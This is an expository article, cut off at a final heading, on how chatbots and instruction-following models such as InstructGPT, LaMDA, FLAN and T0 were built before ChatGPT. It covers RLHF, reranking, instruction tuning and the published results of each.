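# Chatbots and instruction-following models built outside OpenAI before ChatGPT

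## What turns a language model into a chatbot, and what did OpenAI add?

A chatbot is a program that holds a conversation in ordinary language. The most capable ones now run on large language models, which are neural networks trained on very large collections of text. On 30 November 2022 the American company OpenAI released ChatGPT, the first chatbot of this kind to reach a mass audience. Other organisations had been building similar systems for two years or more. Google had LaMDA, a model for open-ended conversation, and FLAN, a model that follows written instructions. BigScience, an open collaboration of academic and industry researchers, had T0, which also follows written instructions. Meta, the owner of Facebook, had put BlenderBot 3 online. DeepMind, a laboratory owned by Google's parent company, had Sparrow, and Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021, had an assistant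 trained to be helpful and harmless. Most of these systems never became available to the general public.

Some people think that several developers were close to building usable chatbots and that OpenAI merely got there first. Others give most of the credit to OpenAI's work on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's judgements of its responses. Weighing these views requires knowing how a developer turns a language model into a chatbot and which parts of that process came from OpenAI.

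### Why a base model does not answer

GPT-3, which OpenAI introduced in 2020, is a base model, meaning a language model trained only to predict the next piece of text. Given some text, it computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word). The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the step. Nothing in this procedure marks the text as a request that needs a reply. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) distinguishes GPT-3's training goal, predicting the next word on internet text, from the goal of safely doing what a user wants.

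OpenAI illustrated the problem with a request to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old in a few sentences. GPT-3 continued with "Explain the theory of gravity to a 6 year old", and then with similar requests about relativity, the big bang and evolution. This is a reasonable prediction, because on the web such a line often appears in a list of essay topics or exercises and is followed by another exercise. Jan Leike, one of the leaders of the OpenAI team, told Axios (*An AI to follow instructions*, 2022) that GPT-3 was trying to "guess a pattern if this was text on a random webpage."

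Language models often had the knowledge to answer a question even when they failed to answer it. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) showed GPT-3 a short piece of code and asked what a list in the code was for. GPT-3 produced four multiple-choice options, as if the question came from an exam paper, but over repeated attempts it answered the question about half the time. A chatbot developer therefore needs both a model with enough knowledge and a way to get that knowledge out reliably. The methods below deal with the second need.

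### Prompting, fine-tuning, reranking and RLHF

The easiest way to make a language model act like a chatbot is to change its prompt, the text it is given to continue, and leave the model itself unchanged. A typical prompt, in the appendix of Ouyang and colleagues' paper, introduces a conversation with an AI assistant that is helpful, creative, clever and very friendly. It then gives a sample greeting and reply, followed by a new message from the human, and stops where the assistant's next line should begin. The most probable continuation is a helpful reply. A "few-shot" prompt works similarly, by placing a few solved examples before the real task. Researchers often use a prompted model as a baseline that any further training has to beat. However, the result depends heavily on the prompt's wording, and ordinary users would not write such prompts themselves.

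Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) takes more work. People write or select good responses to many prompts, and the developer trains the model further on these examples, which makes a helpful reply the probable continuation even without a special preamble. If the examples cover many different tasks, each phrased as a written instruction, the method is called instruction tuning. SFT's weakness is that the model learns only to imitate good responses and gets no information about how bad its own are. OpenAI (2022) also noted in its announcement of ChatGPT that the ideal answer depends on what the model knows, whereas a demonstration reflects what its human author knows. Training a model to copy confident answers about things it does not know therefore teaches it to make things up.

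Reranking uses human judgement to choose among a model's responses, without changing the model. The developer collects people's ratings of responses and trains a second model to predict them. When a user writes, the first model generates several candidate responses, the second scores them, and the user sees only the one with the highest score. Because the first model stays the same, the system uses compute on discarded candidates every time, and it can never show a response better than the best candidate.

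RLHF also begins with a scoring model, called a reward model, but uses it to train the chatbot to produce responses that score highly. This training happens once, and afterwards the chatbot needs to generate only one response to each prompt. RLHF takes the most work of the four methods because it needs human comparisons, a reward model that predicts them well and a reinforcement learning procedure that does not damage the language model.

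### The InstructGPT recipe

In March 2022, Ouyang and colleagues described how OpenAI had applied RLHF to GPT-3 across a broad range of written requests, producing models called InstructGPT. They hired about 40 contractors, called labelers, whom they selected with a screening test. Most of the prompts came from customers who had tried earlier instruction-following models through OpenAI's API, which lets outside developers send text to its models. The labelers had to write the first prompts themselves because customers rarely sent plain instructions to GPT-3.

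The first step is supervised fine-tuning. OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 13,000 prompts, each paired with a labeler's demonstration of a good response. Labelers also wrote more than 11,000 of the prompts. The resulting model can already follow instructions, and all the later steps build on it.

Next come the comparisons. For each of about 33,000 prompts, most of them from customers, a labeler ranked between 4 and 9 responses from best to worst. A ranking of *K* responses contains *K*(*K* − 1)/2 pairs, so four responses yield 6 comparisons and nine yield 36. That is a lot of information for one sitting. The researchers then trained a reward model to minimise a loss, which for a single ranking is:

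$$L(\theta) = -\frac{2}{K(K-1)}\sum_{(a,\,b)} \log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,a) - r_\theta(x,b)\big)$$

*x* is the prompt and (*a*, *b*) is a pair of responses, of which the labeler preferred *a*. The sum Σ runs over all the pairs in the ranking, and the fraction in front divides by their number. The term *r_θ*(*x*, *a*) is the score that the reward model, with adjustable parameters θ, gives to response *a*. The function σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1, with σ(0) = 0.5. Training lowers this loss, averaged over all the rankings.

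The difference between two scores thus determines the probability the reward model assigns to a person choosing one response over the other. If both responses get the same score, the pair adds about 0.69 to the loss, before the division. If the preferred response scores two points higher, the pair adds only 0.13, and if it scores two points lower, 2.13. Training therefore pushes the scores towards the order the labelers chose. Pairs from one ranking overlap heavily, and when the researchers shuffled all the pairs as separate items, the reward model overfitted after a single pass, so they kept the pairs from each prompt together. They used a 6-billion-parameter reward model for every size of InstructGPT, after finding that training could be unstable at 175 billion.

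The last stage is reinforcement learning. A copy of the supervised model receives a customer's prompt and writes a response, the reward model scores it, and the episode ends. An algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) then adjusts the copy so that high-scoring responses become more likely. This stage used about 31,000 customer prompts and no new human labels. The quantity to maximise was:

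$$J(\phi) = \operatorname*{mean}_{x,\,y}\Big[r_\theta(x,y) - \beta\log\frac{p_\phi(y\mid x)}{p_{\text{SFT}}(y\mid x)}\Big] + \gamma\operatorname*{mean}_{z}\big[\log p_\phi(z)\big]$$

Here φ denotes the parameters of the model in training, and *r_θ*(*x*, *y*) is again the reward model's score. The probability of response *y* given prompt *x* is *p_φ*(*y* | *x*) under the model in training and *p*_SFT(*y* | *x*) under the supervised model. The first average is over prompts and the responses that the model in training generates for them.

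The first bracket contains the reward minus a penalty for drifting from the supervised model. If the new model makes a response ten times as likely as the supervised model did, the logarithm is about 2.3, and the penalty lowers the objective by 2.3 times β. A larger β therefore keeps the new model closer to the supervised one. The penalty is needed because the reward model only approximates the labelers' judgments, so training without it can produce bad text that still gets a high reward.

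The second average is over passages *z* from the kind of general text GPT-3 was first trained on, and γ sets its weight. Ouyang and colleagues added this term because plain PPO made the model worse at some standard tests of reading comprehension and translation. Mixing in general text reversed most of the decline. In their paper, "InstructGPT" normally means the version with this term.

Labelers preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time (±3 points), and to GPT-3 with a few-shot prompt 71% of the time (±4 points). They even preferred a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the full-size GPT-3. InstructGPT ranked first overall, followed by the supervised model, GPT-3 with the few-shot prompt, and GPT-3 without it. On tasks where the response should only use information from the supplied text, InstructGPT made up information 21% of the time, compared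 with 41% for GPT-3.

The 85% figure compares a model that went through the full training process with one that had no training in following instructions, so it doesn't separate the effect of the demonstrations from that of the reinforcement learning. The prompted baseline was also a modest effort. Two of the researchers each spent an hour looking for good prompts, and the prompt that the reward model scored highest was used. However, a separate group of labelers who had supplied none of the training data preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate as those who had. The result was also much the same on prompts that customers had written for GPT-3 rather than for instruction-following models.

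The additional training took far less computing power than training GPT-3 itself. Ouyang and colleagues reported that GPT-3 had taken 3,640 petaflop/s-days, while the supervised fine-tuning took 4.9 and the reinforcement learning took 60. A petaflop/s-day is the work done in a day by a machine that performs a thousand trillion operations a second. OpenAI said the process "unlocks" abilities GPT-3 already had, since so little training could not have taught it much that was new. This supports both sides of the dispute about credit, because a small addition made a large difference to users, but any laboratory with a strong base model could have supplied the computing power for it.

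### From GPT-3 to ChatGPT

InstructGPT was still some way from ChatGPT. Its training rewarded individual responses rather than whole conversations, and only 8.4% of the customer prompts were chat. More seriously, Ouyang and colleagues reported that in most cases it followed the user's instructions even when doing so could cause harm. They had told labelers to prioritize helpfulness during training and left refusals for later work.

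The models available to customers also differed slightly from those in the paper. In a footnote to its January 2022 announcement, OpenAI mentioned a "similar but slightly different training method" for the InstructGPT models on its API. Outsiders widely took these to be RLHF models until late that year, when the LessWrong post *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse* corrected the mistake. Commenters on the post reported that, according to OpenAI's index of models, text-davinci-002 came from supervised fine-tuning on human demonstrations and on model outputs that labelers had rated 7 out of 7. OpenAI used the ratings to select training examples, without reinforcement learning. Text-davinci-003 was the first RLHF model in the series that began with text-davinci-001. VentureBeat's *OpenAI debuts ChatGPT and GPT-3.5 series as GPT-4 rumors fly* reported its release in the same week as ChatGPT's.

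The base model had changed in the meantime. *A Comprehensive Capability Analysis of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 Series Models* (2023) traces text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 to code-davinci-002, a model for programming tasks that became the foundation of the GPT-3.5 series. ChatGPT also belongs to that series. The table lists the events in order, starting with the papers in which OpenAI researchers, some with outside co-authors, developed RLHF.

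| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2017 | *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* |
| 2018 | *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* |
| 2019 | *Fine-tuning language models from human preferences* |
| 2020 | *Learning to summarize from human feedback* |
| 2020 | OpenAI introduces GPT-3, a base model |
| January 2021 | A first instruction-following model, with supervised training only, goes on the API as a beta |
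| 27 January 2022 | InstructGPT models become the default on the API |
| Early 2022 | A GPT-3.5 model, the later basis of ChatGPT, finishes training |
| March 2022 | The InstructGPT paper appears |
| During 2022 | OpenAI releases text-davinci-002 (supervised fine-tuning) |
| August 2022 | GPT-4 finishes training; OpenAI keeps it in house |
| 28 November 2022 | OpenAI releases text-davinci-003 (RLHF) |
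| 30 November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT (RLHF) |

For ChatGPT, OpenAI kept the InstructGPT method and changed the data. Human trainers wrote whole conversations in which they played both the user and the assistant, with suggestions from a model. OpenAI mixed these conversations with the InstructGPT data, which it converted into dialogue form. To collect data for the reward model, trainers talked to the chatbot and then ranked alternative versions of one of its messages.

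The new data seem to have mattered a good deal. Liam Fedus, who worked on ChatGPT, told MIT Technology Review's *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built* (2023) that the team had not wanted to oversell it as a fundamental advance, but that the conversational data had a big positive effect. John Schulman, who led the project, offered an explanation in a 2024 interview with Dwarkesh Patel. He said that completing a text "in a nice or helpful way" is a poorly defined task for both labelers and models, whereas most people have an intuitive idea of how a helpful robot should behave. As a result, he said, the labelers' examples were more consistent and the model behaved more coherently.

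ChatGPT also shows roughly how good a chatbot had to be. Here, a *usable chatbot* is one that handles open-ended requests over several turns, refuses most harmful ones, and is good enough for the general public to keep using. These criteria are fairly lenient. ChatGPT met them even though OpenAI warned at launch that it sometimes gave plausible but wrong answers, changed its answer when the user rephrased a question, and sometimes complied with harmful instructions. Plain GPT-3 fails nearly all of the criteria, and InstructGPT fails at least the one on refusals.

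### Three ways for OpenAI's contribution to be missing

Whether chatbots would have come without OpenAI's work depends on which factor one imagines removing. The *counterfactual delay* is how much later a comparable public chatbot would have appeared without a given factor. At least three factors are candidates, and the delay may differ for each.

If OpenAI had not launched ChatGPT but nothing else had changed, every laboratory would still have had the models and methods it had on 29 November 2022. Developers could already use text-davinci-003 through the API, and Schulman told Patel that a chat wrapper around it would have come "decently close" to ChatGPT, though it was less accurate about facts and its own limits. The delay in getting a similar chatbot would then have depended on how soon someone, including OpenAI, chose to release one to the public.

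If OpenAI had never used RLHF but had kept its base models, human demonstrations and dialogues, could supervised training alone have made GPT-3.5 into a usable chatbot? Schulman thought it could have come close, provided that people repeatedly edited the model's outputs and trained it again. text-davinci-002 is also evidence, but weaker than it looks. Leike told a commenter on the LessWrong post that its highly rated training examples came from "a mix of previously trained models". He did not specify how OpenAI had trained those models, and if some were trained with RLHF, text-davinci-002 had learned from RLHF indirectly.

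The broadest counterfactual removes all of OpenAI's RLHF research from 2017 onwards, along with whatever other laboratories learned from the papers and the people who had worked on them. Sparrow and Anthropic's assistant both used RLHF, so neither can prove on its own what would have happened without that research. LaMDA, FLAN, T0 and BlenderBot 3 did not use RLHF, so they are a better guide to how far the field could have got by other means.

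## How did Google build LaMDA without reinforcement learning?

LaMDA grew out of Meena, a chatbot that Google researchers presented in January 2020, a few months before OpenAI introduced GPT-3. Meena had 2.6 billion parameters and learned from 40 billion words of public social media conversations. In *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot*, Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues (2020) trained it only to predict the next message from up to seven earlier ones in the same thread. Because the training text consisted of people replying to each other, the most probable continuation of a message was a reply, so Meena could hold a conversation without a special prompt.

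The researchers measured conversation quality by asking crowdworkers (people paid to do small tasks online) whether each reply made sense in context and whether it was specific to that context. "That's nice" makes sense as a reply to "I love tennis", but it isn't specific because it would suit dozens of other remarks. The second question was necessary because raters judged 70% of replies sensible from a trivial program that answered every question with "I don't know" and every statement with "ok". For DialoGPT, a neural chatbot from Microsoft, the figure was 62%. None of the trivial program's replies counted as specific, so it scored lower than DialoGPT on the average of the two percentages, which the researchers called the sensibleness and specificity average (SSA). In free conversation, Meena's SSA was 79%, compared with 86% for people and 56% for each of two older chatbots, Mitsuku and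 Cleverbot.

Meena already used a simple form of reranking. It generated 20 candidate replies and showed the one to which it had given the highest probability. This raised the SSA by about 10 points over generating a single reply. Using 400 candidates made the replies less sensible, so the model's probabilities were an imperfect guide to quality.

Adiwardana and colleagues also compared versions of Meena that differed in how well they predicted the next token. These differences accounted for 93% of the variation in SSA, and the researchers suggested that better prediction might be enough to reach human-level conversation. Google did not offer a public demonstration because of unsolved problems of safety and bias, according to *Towards a Conversational Agent that Can Chat About…Anything* (Adiwardana and Luong, 2020).

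### A base model on the scale of GPT-3

Google announced LaMDA, short for "Language Model for Dialogue Applications", in May 2021. The Next Web (2021) described demonstrations in which the model spoke as a paper plane and as Pluto, which complained of being an under-appreciated planet. Google (2021) said it looked forward to adding conversation features to Google Assistant, Search and Workspace. In January 2022, Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues (2022) explained in *LaMDA* how they had trained the model.

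The largest LaMDA model had 137 billion parameters, about 50 times as many as Meena, and its training text contained 1.56 trillion words. Half of that text was dialogue from public forums. General web text, Wikipedia and programming sites each made up an eighth, and the last eighth came from other web pages, half of them not in English. The researchers chose this mixture to make the model good at dialogue while keeping it able to do other things, such as write code. Google trained the model for almost 58 days on 1,024 of its own AI chips, using about 4,100 petaflop/s-days of compute, slightly more than GPT-3 had taken.

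Google had a base model of roughly GPT-3's scale. Fine-tuning it into LaMDA took 36 hours on 64 chips, less than 0.2% of the chip time needed to train the base model.

### From ratings to replies

To collect data for fine-tuning, crowdworkers held 6,400 conversations with LaMDA about anything they liked, each 14 to 30 turns long. Five other crowdworkers then rated every reply. They answered Meena's two questions and a new one, whether the reply was interesting, meaning that it would catch someone's attention or was witty, unexpected or insightful. A reply received a label if at least three of the five said yes. Replies that made no sense were automatically counted as neither specific nor interesting.

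Thoppilan and colleagues give two sizes for this dataset, 121,000 turns in one place and 61,000 in another. The dataset has 6,400 conversations of at least 14 turns each, which makes at least 89,600 turns, so the larger figure fits the whole dataset. The smaller figure is about half the larger one and probably counts only LaMDA's turns.

To collect data on safety, crowdworkers held another 8,000 conversations with LaMDA. They chatted naturally in some, raised sensitive topics in others, and tried to provoke bad replies in the rest. Three raters checked each reply against a written list of rules, and a reply counted as safe if, for every rule, at least two of them found no violation. The rules banned slurs and instructions for violence, as well as advice on medical matters, investments and taxes.

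The researchers then trained one network both to write replies and to rate them, which is possible because a rating can be written as text. Some training examples contain a conversation and a reply, and the model learns to predict the reply. Others also contain the name of a quality, such as "sensible", followed by a 1 or a 0, and the model learns to predict only the digit. To score a new reply, the software adds the word "sensible" and takes the probability that the model gives to a 1, written *P*(sensible). Scoring takes little extra computation because the network has already processed the conversation and the reply and has only a few more tokens to go through.

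When a user writes a message, LaMDA generates several candidate replies. The software discards those whose predicted safety falls below a threshold and ranks the rest by

$$\text{score} = 3\,P(\text{sensible}) + P(\text{specific}) + P(\text{interesting})$$

The user sees the candidate with the highest score. The researchers gave sensibleness three times the weight of the other qualities because this worked well on all their measures.

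Suppose a user says they have just started taking guitar lessons, an example from Google's *LaMDA* announcement. The table shows two replies that have passed the safety filter, with invented probabilities.

| Candidate reply | *P*(sensible) | *P*(specific) | *P*(interesting) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "That's nice." | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 2.85 + 0.10 + 0.05 = 3.00 |
| "How exciting! My mom has a vintage Martin that she loves to play." | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.30 | 2.70 + 0.85 + 0.30 = 3.85 |

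The reply about the vintage guitar wins easily, even though it is slightly less certain to make sense. If its *P*(sensible) were only 0.60, its score would drop to 2.95 and "That's nice" would win. With equal weights, the guitar reply would win even then, by 1.75 to 1.10. The triple weight on *P*(sensible) keeps LaMDA from choosing a colourful reply that has a good chance of making no sense.

The researchers also used the scores to select data for fine-tuning. They scored 2.5 million turns of dialogue from the base model's training data, kept the 800,000 that rated as safe, sensible, specific and interesting, and fine-tuned LaMDA to write replies like these. Human judgement therefore affected how LaMDA wrote as well as which of its candidate replies the user saw.

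Instead of using reinforcement learning, Google combined reranking with training LaMDA to imitate selected examples. These examples came from existing conversations, and the scores only determined which ones to copy, whereas InstructGPT learned to write from scores on its own replies. OpenAI trained text-davinci-002 in a similar way to LaMDA, except that OpenAI's examples included the outputs of earlier models.

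Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) point to another difference in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, their paper on Anthropic's assistant. LaMDA's raters judged each reply by itself, whereas those at Anthropic and OpenAI compared replies with each other. A comparison can show which of two replies is better even when both would get the same yes-or-no labels for being sensible, specific and interesting.

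### Checking facts with a search engine

A reply can be sensible, specific and interesting without being true. The instructions told raters to reject anything that seemed factually wrong, but raters who relied on common sense would miss a plausible falsehood. Thoppilan and colleagues therefore connected LaMDA to a search system, a calculator and a translator. LaMDA sends the tools a line of text, and each returns a result if it can. The calculator returns 7856 for "135+7721", and the translator returns "Bonjour" for "hello in French".

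LaMDA learned to use the tools by copying people. Crowdworkers looked for factual claims in its replies, searched for evidence, and rewrote the replies to match it, with links to any web pages they used. The researchers collected 40,000 such turns and trained the model on two tasks. In the first, it reads its draft and writes a search query. In the second, it reads the result and writes either another query or a final reply. Each output begins with a label that determines whether the software sends it to the tools or to the user.

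One of the researchers asked LaMDA what it thought of the sculptures of Rosalie Gascoigne, an Australian artist. The *LaMDA* paper reproduces the steps that the user would normally not see:

1. LaMDA drafted a reply that praised the sculptures and added that Gascoigne had helped to inspire the painter Joan Miró. This is plausible but almost certainly false. Miró worked from 1918 to the late 1960s, and Gascoigne had her first solo exhibitions in the early 1970s.
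2. LaMDA searched for "Miró and Gascoigne". The result was a passage from an Australian gallery's website about how late in life she had begun to exhibit.
3. LaMDA sent the same query again and got the next result, which mentioned that she had practised Japanese flower arrangement before she turned to sculpture.
4. LaMDA wrote its final reply, which left out Miró and told the user about the flower arrangement.

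The software allowed up to four queries in this example, to prevent an endless loop. The search results neither supported nor contradicted the claim about Miró, and LaMDA had learned from the crowdworkers to replace unsupported claims with something it could back up. The final reply was still small talk, but it was more accurate than the draft.

### What the fine-tuning achieved

Thoppilan and colleagues compared base models with fine-tuned ones of the same size. To measure quality, they had each model write the next reply in Meena's test set of 1,477 short conversations. Five crowdworkers rated each reply as before. The safety test used 1,458 turns from conversations in which people had tried to provoke the model. *Groundedness* is the share of replies with claims about the outside world whose claims are supported by a known source. To measure it, three crowdworkers checked replies to 784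 turns on a variety of topics. The table gives results as percentages. "Partly tuned" means the model trained for quality and safety but without the tools.

| Model | Sensible | Specific | Interesting | Safe | Grounded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base, 2 billion | 76.6 | 46.5 | 10.8 | 84.8 | 45.0 |
| Base, 137 billion | 80.2 | 49.8 | 15.8 | 88.0 | 57.9 |
| Partly tuned, 137 billion | 92.8 | 77.1 | 23.2 | 94.6 | 67.9 |
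| LaMDA, 2 billion | 81.8 | 74.8 | 23.4 | 93.8 | 53.0 |
| LaMDA, 137 billion | 92.3 | 79.0 | 25.7 | 95.2 | 73.2 |

Making the base model nearly 70 times larger reduced the share of unsafe replies only from 15.2% to 12%. Thoppilan and colleagues expected this, since a base model learns to reproduce its training text, which contains both safe and unsafe examples. Fine-tuning the larger model cut the share to 4.8%.

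Increasing model size also improved conversation less than Meena's results had suggested. The SSA of the 137-billion-parameter base model works out to 65%, while Meena without its final refinements had scored 72% on the same test set. The comparison is rough because the figures come from separate studies and only half of LaMDA's training text was dialogue, but it doesn't support the idea that better prediction would be enough. Fine-tuning raised LaMDA's SSA to almost 86%.

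Even the 2-billion-parameter LaMDA, trained without reinforcement learning, beat the largest base model on every measure in the table except groundedness. OpenAI reported a similar result for a small InstructGPT a few weeks later. The tests were very different, but both show that a little training on human judgements can improve a model for users more than making it much larger.

The quality scores deserve some scepticism. Raters answered the same three questions that the ranking formula was built to predict, so the researchers had optimised LaMDA for this test. The results also don't separate the effect of choosing among candidates from that of the 800,000 selected turns, because the partly tuned model had both. LaMDA's replies were more interesting than those crowdworkers wrote for comparison, but Thoppilan and colleagues call this a weak baseline, since the crowdworkers had little training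 and no incentive to write well.

More than a quarter of the LaMDA replies that made claims about the world lacked adequate support, even with a search engine available, so the groundedness score is less impressive than it looks beside the others. LaMDA supplied a link to a source for 65% of the claims that called for one. Crowdworkers who could use the same tools did much better.

### Good conversation and general assistance

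The tests measured a narrow kind of ability. Adiwardana and colleagues had acknowledged that their 1,477 conversations were mostly social talk about hobbies, opinions, feelings and the like. The set included no basic arithmetic or factual questions such as how fast a cheetah runs, and no conversation had more than three turns before the reply. LaMDA's other tests added provocation and factual topics, but they too scored one conversational reply at a time. None of the tests measured whether LaMDA could draft a letter, summarise a document, write a working program or follow a long list of instructions.

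LaMDA's training also did not specifically teach it to do what users asked. Google's crowdworkers talked to LaMDA about any topic, and raters judged whether its replies were good conversation. By contrast, Bai and colleagues told Anthropic's crowdworkers to ask for help with tasks such as writing and editing documents, and to choose the more helpful of two responses. In one sample exchange that Thoppilan and colleagues published, a user asked about cool places to visit in Canada. The base model recommended Banff National Park and Lake Louise. LaMDA's reply was pleasant and sensible but did not answer the question. It said there was a lot to talk about when it came to Canada and asked what the user liked to do.

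LaMDA also tended to talk as if it were a person with its own experiences. When asked how long pickling takes, it described how it fermented its own cucumbers. The researchers ignored these invented claims when testing groundedness because they treated them as part of an improvised persona. Such claims suit a conversation partner better than an assistant whose users want reliable information.

The experiment that came closest to testing usefulness gave LaMDA two roles. In one it spoke as Mount Everest and taught facts about the mountain, and in the other it recommended music. The researchers set up the Everest role just by placing a one-line greeting at the start of the conversation. Crowdworkers chatted with LaMDA and with the base model in both roles, for 600 turns in total, and others judged whether each reply was correct and useful. As Mount Everest, LaMDA was helpful in 65% of its replies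 and the base model in 18%. For music the figures were 57% and 31%. Fine-tuning for conversation therefore also made the model more helpful, though more than a third of its replies were still not helpful, even in roles the researchers had chosen.

The sample dialogues suggest that LaMDA could do some of a general assistant's work, but unreliably. It wrote a correct Python function to reverse a string, but its C++ version called a reversing function that LaMDA hadn't written. It gave a recipe for key lime pie, and it told a story in French and then in German and English, though the story made little sense in any of them. It correctly added 1,736,271 and 284,617,183. But when a user asked how many apples would be left after giving away 18,371 of 184,624, it answered 164,292 instead of 166,253, and when the user rephrased the question, it answered 6. Thoppilan and colleagues selected these dialogues,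 so the examples don't show how often LaMDA succeeded at such tasks.

The evidence suggests that LaMDA was not yet equivalent to ChatGPT. It met part of the standard for a usable chatbot, since it could keep up a conversation over many turns and usually avoided harmful replies. It was convincing enough that one Google engineer, Blake Lemoine, came to believe it was sentient. However, nobody had shown that it could handle the range of requests that people brought to ChatGPT, or that the general public would keep using it. In August 2022, Google began letting outsiders try LaMDA through its AI Test Kitchen app, but only in a few restricted demonstrations.

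Ten months before ChatGPT, Google published a method for making a base model of GPT-3's scale good at conversation, using human ratings and no reinforcement learning. The ratings didn't cover whether a reply carried out the user's request. That seems to have been a choice about what to measure rather than a limit of the method, since the raters could have answered a fourth question, about helpfulness, and the same network could have learned to predict their answers. Google may not have seen much reason to ask about helpfulness. Jeff Dean, the company's chief scientist, told Patel in 2025 that Google had viewed chatbots from the perspective of search and had not quite appreciated how useful they could be for other tasks.

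LaMDA's results don't show how good such an assistant would have been. Reranking can only choose among the replies the model generates, and public forums are a poor source of examples for drafting or summarising. Google would probably have needed new demonstrations of those tasks, or some other supply of instructions paired with good answers. Another group at the company had already found such a supply in public datasets and used it to train LaMDA's base model to follow instructions, calling the result FLAN.

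## Could instruction tuning on public datasets have produced an assistant?

Language-processing researchers had spent years building labelled datasets, in which every input comes with a correct answer. One pairs film reviews with a verdict of positive or negative, another pairs English sentences with French translations, and many more were free to download. In September 2021, *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* introduced FLAN, short for "Finetuned Language Net". Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) reworded 62 of the public datasets as written instructions and fine-tuned LaMDA's 137-billion-parameter base model on them. A month later, *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization* (Webson, Raffel and colleagues, 2021) presented BigScience's T0, which was built in much the same way from a far smaller model.

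Both groups could do instruction tuning without paying anyone to write demonstrations or rate responses, because the public datasets already contained the answers. If such tuning had been enough to make a good assistant, any laboratory with a strong base model could have built one by the end of 2021.

### Turning a labelled item into an instruction

One example is natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. A dataset for this task typically stores each item as two sentences and a number, which is 0 if the second sentence follows from the first, 1 if it may or may not be true, and 2 if it contradicts the first. A template turns the item into ordinary language. The table shows an invented item in three templates. The first comes from Webson and colleagues, the second uses FLAN's wording, and the third is an invented example of a template that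 reverses the task.

| Form | What the model receives | What it learns to write |
|---|---|---|
| Raw item | "The dog is asleep in the garden." / "The dog is outdoors." | 0 |
| T0 template | If "The dog is asleep in the garden" is true, is it also true that "The dog is outdoors"? | Yes |
| FLAN template | Premise: The dog is asleep in the garden. Hypothesis: The dog is outdoors. Does the premise entail the hypothesis? | Yes |
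| Reversed task | Write a sentence that must be true if the dog is asleep in the garden. | The dog is outdoors. |

Wei and colleagues wrote ten templates for each dataset, up to three of which reversed the task. For a dataset of film reviews, for example, a reversed template asked the model to write a review. For classification tasks, they also listed the permitted answers after the question. They used at most 30,000 examples from each dataset so that the largest ones would not dominate. The fine-tuning took about 60 hours on 128 processor cores and used less than 2% as many training steps as the base model's original training.

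BigScience put out an open call for templates, and 36 people from 24 institutions contributed. It encouraged them to vary their style. In one template, the writer poses as an administrator of the question-and-answer website Quora and asks whether two posts are duplicates that can be merged. When the T0 paper appeared, the collection contained 2,073 templates for 177 datasets, though T0 was trained on only 39 of those datasets.

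### Holding out whole types of task

The aim was a model that could follow instructions for tasks it had not been trained on. Wei and colleagues sorted their 62 datasets into 12 clusters, such as translation, summarization, sentiment analysis and reading comprehension. To test FLAN on natural language inference, they trained a version without any inference datasets, and also without the paraphrase datasets because the two tasks are so similar. They had to train a separate version for each cluster they tested. Webson and colleagues instead trained a single T0 and held out four types of task from the start: inference, sentence completion, identifying what a pronoun refers to, and identifying which sense of a word a sentence uses.

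Both groups tested their models "zero-shot", meaning the prompt contained the instruction but no solved examples. The table shows four of FLAN's results as percentages of correct answers. FLAN's scores are averages over several templates.

| Test | Chance | FLAN's base model | GPT-3 | FLAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inference (RTE) | 50 | 73.3 | 63.5 | 78.3 |
| Science questions (OpenbookQA) | 25 | 41.8 | 57.6 | 77.4 |
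| Choosing a story's ending (StoryCloze) | 50 | 79.5 | 83.2 | 92.2 |
| Resolving pronouns (Winogrande) | 50 | 68.3 | 70.2 | 67.3 |

FLAN beat GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets when Wei and colleagues used the template that had worked best on separate development data. On 10 datasets, it beat GPT-3 even when GPT-3 was given a few-shot prompt. FLAN did worst on tasks such as Winogrande, where the model only has to complete a sentence. A base model already does that, so an instruction adds little, and FLAN beat its own base model on only three of seven such tasks.

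The instructions accounted for much of the gain. Wei and colleagues also fine-tuned the base model on the same items without instructions, and it averaged 37.3 on four held-out clusters, compared with 55.2 for FLAN. When they labelled each item with only the name of its dataset, the average was about 47. The untuned base model was close to useless at following plain instructions for tasks that required writing. Asked to translate "The dog runs" into French, it continued with "The dog runs after the cat".

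T0 was built on T5, an openly available Google model, and had 11 billion parameters, about a sixteenth as many as GPT-3. It matched or beat GPT-3 on 9 of 11 held-out datasets. T0 may also have been less sensitive to how prompts were worded. Webson and colleagues gave GPT-3 ten differently worded prompts for one inference dataset, and with nine of them GPT-3 did little better than guessing.

The two groups got different results with small models. Wei and colleagues tested five model sizes and found that instruction tuning improved performance on held-out tasks at 68 and 137 billion parameters but worsened it at 8 billion and below. They suggested that learning about 40 tasks might use up a small model's whole capacity. Webson and colleagues, however, found gains in a model with just 3 billion parameters. They gave as possible reasons their more varied templates and T5's different design, in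 which one part of the network reads the input and another writes the output.

Later evidence counts against model size as the obstacle. In November 2022, Sutawika, Biderman and colleagues reported in *Crosslingual Generalization through Multitask Finetuning* that instruction tuning improved a 560-million-parameter version of BLOOM, a BigScience model with the same general design as GPT-3 and FLAN. Untuned BLOOM scored close to chance on the paper's tests, so it had much room to improve. Still, instruction tuning does not seem to have required a model that only a few companies could afford.

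These tests required the models to write very little. For multiple-choice tasks, Webson and colleagues computed the probability that T0 assigned to each permitted answer and counted the most probable one as its choice, so T0 did not have to write anything. In training, both groups cut off answers at 256 tokens, or roughly 200 words, and most answers were far shorter.

Wei and colleagues published some longer samples, including a story about a carrot. To get the story, they imposed a minimum length, generated sixteen versions and kept the most probable. They also reported that FLAN could not reliably return the second word of a sentence and that, when asked to answer a question in Danish, it translated the question into Danish.

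### OpenAI's test on its customers' requests

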